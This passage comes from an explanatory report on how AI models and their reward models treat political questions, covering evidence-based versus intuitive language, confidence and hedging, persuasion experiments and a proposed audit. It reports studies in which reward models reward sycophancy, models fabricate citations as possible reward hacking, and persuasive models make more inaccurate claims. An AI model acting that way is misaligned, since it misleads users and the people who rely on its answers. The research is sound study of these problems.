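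They then asked eight questions, such as how to improve America. With the users' views in memory, ChatGPT recommended better education to both, but for different reasons. For the conservative user, it emphasized teaching national history and values to bring people together, and for the liberal user, funding for public schools and social mobility. With custom instructions, it also suggested finishing border barriers to the conservative user, and clean energy and automatic voter registration to the liberal one.

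The answers differed less when the questions were about facts. Both users got similar accounts of how climate change affects the world. When the researchers asked for recent news and scientific developments, they found no relationship between the user's views and the stories ChatGPT chose.

The study was small, and a language model's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Word overlap averaged 23% between the conservative user's answers through memory and those through custom instructions, and 24% between the conservative and liberal users' answers. The overlap therefore does not show that political views caused the differences, and the conclusion depends mostly on the researchers' reading of a few dozen answers.

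Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also avoided questions with a single correct answer. They could therefore see which priorities and reasons ChatGPT chose, but not whether it cited different studies to people who disagreed about the same fact.

Jain and colleagues also tested political explanations, but with real students instead of invented users. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and healthcare. The students compared explanations written with and without their conversation history, and rated on a four-point scale how well each reflected their views.

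On average, the conversation history made no significant difference. But when a model could correctly infer a student's politics from it, the model's explanations matched the student's views more closely, by roughly a quarter to half a point. A user who never reveals political views is therefore less likely to get a tailored explanation than one who often does.

A conservative student might give a higher rating because the model chose a different immigration policy, defended the same policy with different facts, or used words that conservatives like. The study does not separate these possibilities, so it shows that explanations can move toward a user's viewpoint but not that assistants choose different evidence.

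## What preference training and reward models favor

Preference training probably influences how an assistant writes about politics, because it moves the assistant toward answers that a reward model scores highly. Researchers can test a reward model directly by giving it two versions of an answer and comparing the scores. Most of these tests concern confidence, so they provide little information about how reward models score evidence-based and intuition-based language.

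### From pairs of answers to scores

To make a reward model, developers usually start with a language model already tuned on example answers. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They then train the model on raters' choices between pairs of answers.

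Training requires a rule that connects two scores with a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Elle (2025) sets out in *Reward Model Perspectives*. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power of x, where e is about 2.718. If both answers have the same score, answer A's predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, two points to about 88%, and three points to about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 4 lead to the same prediction as −1 and −2.

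The training program then adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores the border-county answer about the minimum wage one point above the shopkeeper answer. The loss is 0.31 if the rater also preferred the border-county answer, and 1.31 if the rater preferred the shopkeeper answer. Training changes the scores more when the loss is larger.

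Raters often disagree. If 60% of them prefer the border-county answer, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that answer about 0.41 points higher than the other, because this gap corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers it. Raters never have to give a reason, so if the answers they prefer also tend to be longer or more confident, the reward model may learn to score length or confidence instead of evidence.

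### From scores to habits

When developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started as. Under the standard form of this penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of answer A over answer B by:

> exp((rA − rB) / β)

The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. With a lead of 0.41 points and an illustrative β of 0.2, the odds of the border-county answer increase about 7.6 times. An assistant that wrote the two answers equally often before training would write the border-county answer 88% of the time afterward, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. Real training only approximates this calculation, but it shows how training can amplify a mild preference among raters.

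### Hedges lose points

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores expressions of confidence. The prompts were questions about the capitals of various countries, and the responses were 30 common openings, such as "I think it's".

| Type of opening | Example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "The answer is" | 4.03 |
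| **Strengthened** | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| **Hedged** | "I think it's" | −1.86 |

With these averages, the preference formula gives a plain opening a more than 99% chance of being preferred over a hedged one and a 96% chance of being preferred over a strengthened one. This reward model therefore penalized hedges and did not reward emphasis.

The human choices show a similar but much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues examined four collections of paired answers that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengthening phrases appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones.

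Raters may have rejected hedged answers for their mistakes rather than for the hedging. When Zhou's team asked nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confidently worded ones. If hedged answers in the training pairs were also worse on average, the reward model could have learned to treat hedging as a sign of error.

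The researchers also found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, and a version of GPT-3 tuned only on example answers, used more hedges than strengthening phrases. After RLHF, the models used more strengthening phrases than hedges. This can be consistent with plain statements getting the highest rewards, because most of the prompts asked the models to express certainty or explain their thinking. With the basic prompt, only 5% of answers contained any confidence marker.

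Readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In an experiment, 25 people saw a trivia question and the beginning of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty, but about 10% when it was hedged. An assistant that drops its hedges will therefore sound confident, even if it never writes "certainly".

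In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and lists training for helpfulness as one source of such overconfidence, along with the training data and the context of the conversation.

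### Stated confidence

Leng's team tested numerical confidence instead of phrases. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard set of preference pairs, using high scores from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. When two answers were identical except for this number, the reward models consistently scored the one with the higher confidence above the other, even for answers labeled the worse of their pair in the original data.

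This is consistent with Zhou's finding that emphasis scores lower than a plain statement. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence, while Zhou's team also included answers that did not mention confidence. Both found that a reward model penalizes expressions of low confidence.

Models also stated higher confidence after preference training. On a test of common-sense questions, their confidence scores had varied widely before the training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

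Leng's team reduced the problem by training reward models to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On a set of math problems, a Llama model trained with this method had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained in the usual way, meaning its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its accuracy was also 2.73 percentage points higher.

### The penalty in newer reward models

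In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty persists in recent reward models. They tested five openly available models on four sets of questions with known answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They presented each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

An ideal reward model would prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one whether or not it was hedged. In the study, hedging the correct answer made the models choose it 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The researchers then applied a correction, with these results:

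| Reward model | Penalty before correction (percentage points) | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAssistant DeBERTa** | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| **AllenAI-Llama-8B** | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| **Skywork-Qwen-8B** | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| **Skywork-Llama-8B** | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| **Skywork-Qwen-0.6B** | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou's team had tested, has the smallest penalty. But its accuracy was already at about chance level on the math problems without hedges, so it had less room to fall.

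Skywork-Llama-8B led a major ranking of reward models at the time of the study. On exam questions from many subjects, it scored a hedged correct answer higher than a direct wrong one only 46.3% of the time before the correction and 73.0% after. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time before the correction and 47.1% after.

The penalty was not universal. On a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time, even without the correction.

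To make the correction, Fein and colleagues recorded the list of numbers with which the model internally represents each answer. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed this direction from the representation h of every new answer before the model scored it:

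> corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer's representation points in the hedging direction. The correction needs no retraining, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still usually preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but mostly preferred hedged answers where they had been wrong.

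The same method failed to correct reward models' tendency to favor agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as making the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. A reward model may therefore favor an answer that agrees with a diner owner about the minimum wage, whatever the answer's style.

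Zhou's and Fein's teams both measured how reward models score hedges on questions that have a correct answer, but much of political debate is about questions that don't. Outside researchers also can't run these tests on the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because those models are private.

### "I believe" and "common sense"

The penalty on hedges probably also discourages some intuition-based language. Ulmer and colleagues list "think" and "believe" among the words that express how certain a speaker is, and Lasser's team started with "believe", among other words, when they built their belief-speaking list. A reward model that gives a low score to "I believe a moderate increase costs few jobs" is penalizing a sentence that is both hedged and intuition-based.

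The penalty on hedging has no obvious effect on confident intuition, such as "it is obvious to anyone with common sense". The closest phrases in Zhou's test are those that strengthen a claim, which scored above hedges but below plain statements. But the penalty could affect hedged evidence. "The studies suggest" summarizes mixed research more accurately than "the studies show", but a reward model might score it lower.

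Comparing an assistant's EMI scores before and after preference training can therefore be misleading. If training only removed "I believe" from the beginning of unsupported claims, the scores would tend to rise because "believe" is on the older intuition list. The assistant would seem more evidence-based even though it cited no new evidence.

Length could matter too, because it takes more words to describe a study than to state an opinion. Fein and colleagues compared short correct answers to math problems, averaging 171 words, with long versions averaging 477 words. The DeBERTa reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was short and 83.7% when it was long. The AllenAI model's rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove an older preference for long answers went too far. An answer that explains its evidence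 at length could therefore score higher or lower, depending on the reward model.

### Why raters might prefer evidence

Research on how people judge thinking suggests that raters could favor evidence-based answers. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies in which people or language models read short descriptions of someone solving complex problems, either by following their intuition and answering quickly or by reflecting deeply and taking a long time. Some descriptions also included how accurate the person's answers were.

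Participants rated how good and smart the person was, and whether they would follow the person's advice. They rated the deliberate thinker higher even when both thinkers were equally accurate, including in a study where both scored 95%. The preference was strongest when the description did not mention accuracy. It also appeared in samples from France and India, and among participants who had only a few seconds to respond.

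One study tested whether people would show this preference when money was at stake. Participants bet on one of four profiles and could win a pound if that person solved a problem correctly. Of the participants, 76.8% chose the accurate deliberate thinker and 21.6% chose the accurate intuitive one.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same preference when the researchers gave them the descriptions 240 times each. Their average ratings differed from people's by less than 7% of the scale. If this preference affects how raters judge answers, it could influence preference training whether the raters are people or language models.

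However, participants judged descriptions of people, while raters in preference training judge the answers themselves. A rater might see careful thought in a comparison of neighboring counties, but also in an argument about fairness. Deliberate thinking also differs from using evidence, since a person can think for a long time about a moral question without looking at any data.

The preference for deliberate over intuitive thinking may be weaker in politics, where many questions involve values. De Neys and Raoelison expect it not to extend to highly subjective choices, such as romantic ones. In an interview for *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025), De Neys says people may want to rely on intuition when a decision involves values, and suggests political decision-making as a subject for future research.

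How a model reasons is also separate from what raters like. According to *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, text-davinci-003, the most capable GPT-3 model before ChatGPT, fell for trick questions more often than people did. ChatGPT models avoided most of these mistakes, apparently because they wrote out their reasoning step by step. Zhou's team lists text-davinci-003 as trained with RLHF, so preference training alone did not stop it from giving quick, intuitive answers.

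### Citations before and after training

Some evidence suggests that training makes models cite more. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested openly available models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Models with further training cited more than base models, but they also invented citations far more often, with a fabrication rate of 56.7% compared with 4.8%.

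Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, such as their number, but not on whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. A rater who is impressed by citations but never checks them might choose the same way.

The experiment does not prove that rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi built the preference model for this study, and no developer had used it to train an assistant. A further-trained model might also invent citations because it is better at following instructions, including a request for sources. Asking for citations increased fabrication far more in the further-trained models than in the base models, which supports this explanation.

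Before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. The results did not show this. To settle the question, a researcher would have to train models with different rewards and compare how often they invent sources.

### How tuned models write

Tuned models also write in a less personal style than base models. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of human-written texts such as news articles, podcasts and novels, and asked them to write the next 500 in the same style. They compared the results with the original continuations on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

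The base versions of Llama 3 were closest to the human texts. The tuned versions and GPT-4o wrote in a dense style with many nouns. They used nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "reduction" from "reduce") at about 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Larger models had much the same style as smaller ones.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference training, because most tuned models have also learned from example answers. Reinhart and colleagues point out that companies do not publish enough about their training for anyone to identify the cause.

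A dense style can make an answer sound like research even when it presents no evidence. "The implementation of an increase may produce a reduction in employment" has more nouns than "if you raise wages, some people may lose their jobs", but it gives no more evidence for the claim. Several nominalizations, including "investigation", "examination" and "correction", are on the evidence list from the Congress study, while "deception" and "suggestion" are on the intuition list. The effect of a dense style on an EMI score would therefore depend on which nouns the model used.

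*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measures pronoun use, which is closer to intuition-based language. In a study with human users, essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns than essays people wrote themselves, which the researchers interpret as a shift away from arguments based on personal experience. Even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A user who asks an assistant to polish a story about working for the minimum wage may therefore get back a less personal version. The pronoun counts do not show whether the models replaced personal experience with data.

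### Political statements

Reward models can also favor one side of a political debate when both sides use a similar style. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. They told it to keep the statements in each pair as similar as possible in style and length. Three openly available reward models, including the OpenAssistant model from Zhou's test, gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

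Developers had trained these reward models on ordinary human preferences, which could include political opinions, so the researchers trained new ones to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of scientific and everyday facts. They found very little political content in the collections and removed it. The new reward models still gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and collection.

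The lean differed by topic. Each number in the following table is the study's overall effect plus its estimate for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the direction and the differences within a column are meaningful.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate change** | −1.37 | −0.07 |
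| **Labor unions** | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| **Minimum wage** | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| **Death penalty** | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| **Taxation** | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On the minimum wage, the ordinary reward models favored left-leaning statements, but those trained on facts showed almost no preference. On taxes, both kinds slightly favored right-leaning statements.

Fulay and colleagues considered whether the lean came from wording. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalize both. To check, they trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on one of the four collections, a set of facts and falsehoods written by language models. Wording may explain the lean there, but the other three collections showed no clear relationship, and the cause remains unknown.

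Elle's study of seven reward models had a different result. It compared their scores for answers to survey questions with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the South who had less formal education, which few would expect if the models simply leaned left.

Two of the reward models were in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. The methods differed more. Fulay's team checked which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle compared the spread of scores across several answers with the spread of opinion in each group. A reward model that gave similar scores to every answer could match a group whose members disagreed, even if the model had no clear political position. The survey also covered personal relationships and other subjects outside politics.

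Neither study tested whether the statements were supported by evidence or by intuition. A reward model's left lean could raise the score of a left-leaning appeal to fairness as well as a left-leaning summary of research. The results for models trained on facts also show that rewarding true statements can change which side a reward model favors.

### Separating evidence from confidence

No published test appears to have varied evidence and confidence separately in answers scored by a reward model, so there is no direct evidence that preference training favors confident intuitive framing, or that it favors evidence-based language over equally confident intuition.

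*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralize its tone, formatting or length while keeping its content, then measures how much its reward-model score lead over the rejected answer changes. If the original led by 1.2 points and the neutral version trailed by 0.3, the reward model's choice depended on surface features. This method could show whether a confident tone affects the score, but it doesn't fully fit a comparison between appeals to common sense and data, because replacing one with the other changes the content as well as the tone.

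*RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model strengthen or weaken one feature of an answer with the smallest possible edit, and instructs it not to add facts, reasoning or examples. The method would work well for changing "studies show" to "studies suggest", but it could not turn the shopkeeper's story into a comparison of counties, because that would require new facts.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow a particular user's values and style preferences. One of the style preferences is for humble, tentative answers that acknowledge uncertainty, so the test can show whether a reward model stops penalizing hedges when a user wants them. But a preference for tentative answers does not specify whether data or personal conviction should support the claim.

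## Why more evidence-based language is not always a better answer

Training that led assistants to use more facts and data in their political answers would benefit users only if the facts were right and facts could answer the question. In experiments on persuasion, models often became less accurate as they made more factual claims. Some political questions, such as whether the death penalty is just, also have parts that no data can answer.

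### Persuading people with facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, a model tried to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the groups measures how persuasive the models were.

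Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to ask about the participant's views and listen before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction.

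The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training on open models. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no significant difference. The other method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind rather than which reply raters would prefer. At each turn, it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies, which added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

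To find out why some conversations persuaded more than others, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages and calculated claim density, the number of claims per conversation. Instructions that led to more claims also persuaded more people. The correlation was 0.77, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point rise in persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had tuned themselves.

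### More claims, more errors

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also lowered the share of accurate claims:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
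| **Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts** | Higher | −16 |
| **Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts** | Higher | −14 and −10 in two experiments |
| **Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024** | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| **Choosing replies with the reward model (open models)** | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| **Imitating persuasive conversations (open models)** | No significant change | +4.9 |

When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. By a rough calculation, participants in the first group read about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, while those in the second read at most eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones. Telling the model to use facts gave people more accurate claims, but it increased the number of inaccurate ones even more.

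The errors themselves do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. However, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They conclude that the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

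The accuracy ratings are reasonably good but imperfect. In a preprint of the study, the researchers report that the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers saw only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o. The rating model may also have given low scores to obscure but true details that it could not confirm online. If such details are more common in answers full of facts, the real drop in accuracy is smaller than the measured one.

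Nobody has calculated EMI scores for these conversations. But the most persuasive instruction asked for facts and evidence, so it very likely made the models' language more evidence-based even as they became less accurate.

An assistant answering a question without instructions to persuade has less reason to make many claims. Even so, the two versions of GPT-4o in the table differed only in OpenAI's own training, so a model can become more persuasive and less accurate without researchers training it to persuade. But among open models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

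### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points. The models, again instructed to provide information, moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

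The models could also write far more than the debaters, whose average message was 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A model produced 294 words in less than a second. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore limited some of the models to roughly human length and speed. These models' claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their advantage disappeared against debaters who had by then received about eight hours of coaching. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

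Claim density seems to explain much of the models' advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect an advantage for AI.

But the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The limited models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. The limits also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

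Confident wording does not explain the models' advantage over people. The models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did, and adjusting for both did not reduce the advantage.

Participants could hardly tell when claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only weakly (0.05) with feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. If raters in preference training judge answers the same way, they could reward an answer for containing many facts whether or not the facts are right. Neither study tested this experimentally.

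The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were much less accurate. The researchers think a person who talks to one of the accurate models instead of reading a misleading campaign message could end up better informed.

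### Errors about the 2026 midterms

Chatbots also get facts wrong when nobody has told them to persuade. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used questions people commonly type into Google.

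*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. Claude's errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

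Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a connection for developers instead of the public website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two and found that they gave similar answers.

These services gave roughly ten citations per answer, or about 1.57 million across the full collection of 151,872 answers, which also covers candidates and their policies. A voter who saw a row of links under a wrong deadline might reasonably have trusted the deadline.

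A real citation can also lead to false data. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up its survey results. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the firm's polls had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had used them too. An assistant that wrote "a recent poll puts her three points ahead" would have been citing a source that professionals also trusted.

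Such errors may become rarer. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms, found that accuracy was improving, although answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent.

### What evidence can settle about the death penalty

A registration deadline has one correct answer. Whether the death penalty is just does not, although part of the question is about facts.

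One factual question in the death penalty debate is whether executions deter murder. In 1975, the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States had prevented seven or eight murders. Later researchers found that such estimates change greatly with small changes in method. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies do not show whether the death penalty raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect. One problem was that the studies did not account for the other punishments murderers could face, such as life in prison.

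Better studies might one day show whether the death penalty deters murder, but they could not show what a murderer deserves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that even a society about to dissolve should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. The execution could no longer protect that society, so evidence about deterrence has no bearing on his argument, or on the opposing view that a state must never kill a prisoner.

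Other arguments combine facts and values. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that if each execution saves many lives, a government may be morally required to use the death penalty. Carol Steiker, another legal scholar, replied that deliberate killing by the state can be unjust even if it prevents murders. All three could agree on how many murders executions prevent and still disagree about whether the state should carry them out.

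An assistant can separate the parts of the question:

| Part of the question | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Do executions deter murder? | Research, including its limits |
| How often do courts sentence innocent people to death? | Data. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. |
| Does a murderer deserve to die? | Moral positions, stated as such |
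| What risk of executing an innocent person is acceptable? | The estimated error rate, and a moral judgment about it |

An answer could then show how each value leads to a conclusion. The following example is invented:

> Researchers do not know whether executions deter murder. If you think murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on crime, this uncertainty will not change your mind. If you would accept executions only because they save lives, the case for them is unproven. And if you think the state must never risk killing an innocent person, the rate of wrongful convictions may be enough for you to oppose executions.

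This answer uses research where it is relevant and gives no opinion of its own, although its moral statements might lower its EMI score.

### Should an assistant keep to the evidence?

The case for keeping to the evidence resembles the sociologist Max Weber's argument about university teachers in his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917). Weber thought it irresponsible for teachers to promote their political views to students who had to sit and listen. He wanted them to present the facts, including those inconvenient for their own side, explain what a given goal would require, and let students choose their own goals. An assistant talks to far more people than any lecturer, so a slant in its values could do more harm.

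However, an answer that leaves out opinions can still favor one side through its choice of facts, and even the wording of a single fact can contain a moral choice. "There is no good evidence that the death penalty deters murder" is a fair summary of the 2012 report, and so is "there is no good evidence that it fails to deter murder". The first sentence suggests that supporters have to prove their case, and the second that opponents do. Who should have the burden of proof depends partly on whether it would be worse to execute people for no benefit or to let preventable murders happen.

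The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

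Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability has still accepted the claim that the probability is correct. In 2013, Gregor Betz defended value-free science by arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until those statements are beyond reasonable doubt, so that they no longer have to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

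Betz's solution suits assistants well, because "researchers do not know whether executions deter murder" favors neither side. But it depends on hedges, which many reward models penalize. If training turned that sentence into "executions do not deter murder", it would bring back the value judgment the hedge avoided.

Some political philosophers object more broadly to treating calm, factual argument as the standard for good debate. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), Iris Marion Young argued that this standard favors people who have learned to speak that way and hides what others know from experience. One of Young's examples is wheelchair users who ask their university to spend money on access. Much of their case consists of telling others about obstacles that people who don't use wheelchairs may never have noticed. An assistant that gave only the cost of ramps and the number of wheelchair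 users would leave out the experiences that explain why the money is needed.

Seyla Benhabib replied in the same book that stories have a place in everyday conversation, but that public institutions must justify their decisions with reasons everyone can assess. A moving story may also describe an unusual case, and some people tell their stories better than others. In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), John Dryzek took a middle position, accepting stories and rhetoric if they do not coerce anyone and connect the particular case to something more general.

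Dryzek's second condition can be adapted for assistants. An assistant has no experience of prison or of losing a relative to murder, so it should not speak as if it did. But it can report what an exonerated prisoner or a victim's family has said, name the source, and add how common such cases are. The prisoner's story shows what is at stake in a wrongful conviction, and the 4% estimate shows that the case is not isolated. This seems better than leaving out experience, provided the assistant treats the experiences behind opposing views the same way.

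Helping someone choose a candidate also involves facts and values. Bot Mutiny describes an NPR test of five chatbots with three invented New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend anyone. After the reporters added that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to a liberal voter who cared about abortion rights and to a conservative voter who opposed gun regulations. None gave a list to an independent voter concerned about the cost of living.

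Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts. This distinction is reasonable because once a voter names abortion rights as the priority, finding candidates who support them is mostly a matter of fact. Many candidates promise to lower the cost of living, so a list for the independent voter would have required judging whose policies would work. Even the liberal voter's list leaves out everything else that voter may care about, so an assistant that gives such a list should state which criterion it used.

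## How to audit an assistant and its reward model

The proposed protocol below measures the style of assistants' political answers and tests reward models on evidence and confidence separately. No team has run the whole protocol, but most of its parts come from published studies.

### Choosing the questions

The audit needs three kinds of questions: empirical ones, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment; moral ones, such as whether the death penalty is just; and mixed ones that depend on both facts and values, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Twenty topics of each kind would be a reasonable start. On the empirical topics, the evidence should count against the left's views about as often as the right's. Otherwise an assistant could seem to favor one side just because it cites a lot of research.

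It can be hard to tell whether a question asks for information or an opinion. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, asked people to make this distinction. On real prompts, agreement between their labels and the intended ones (kappa) was only 0.40 for information and 0.27 for opinions, compared with 0.97 for requests for help with writing. People tended to read "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?" as a request for information, although the answer depends partly on what counts as a benefit. Several people should therefore sort the audit's questions independently, and the team should report disputed questions separately.

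Each topic then needs five versions, as in this invented example. The final question stays the same, so that only the user's lead-in changes.

| Wording | Side | Lead-in to "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | None | (none) |
| **Evidence-styled** | Against an increase | "I read a study that found fewer teenage jobs after an increase." |
| **Evidence-styled** | For an increase | "I read a study that found no drop in employment after an increase." |
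| **Belief-styled** | Against an increase | "It's just common sense that employers hire fewer people when wages go up." |
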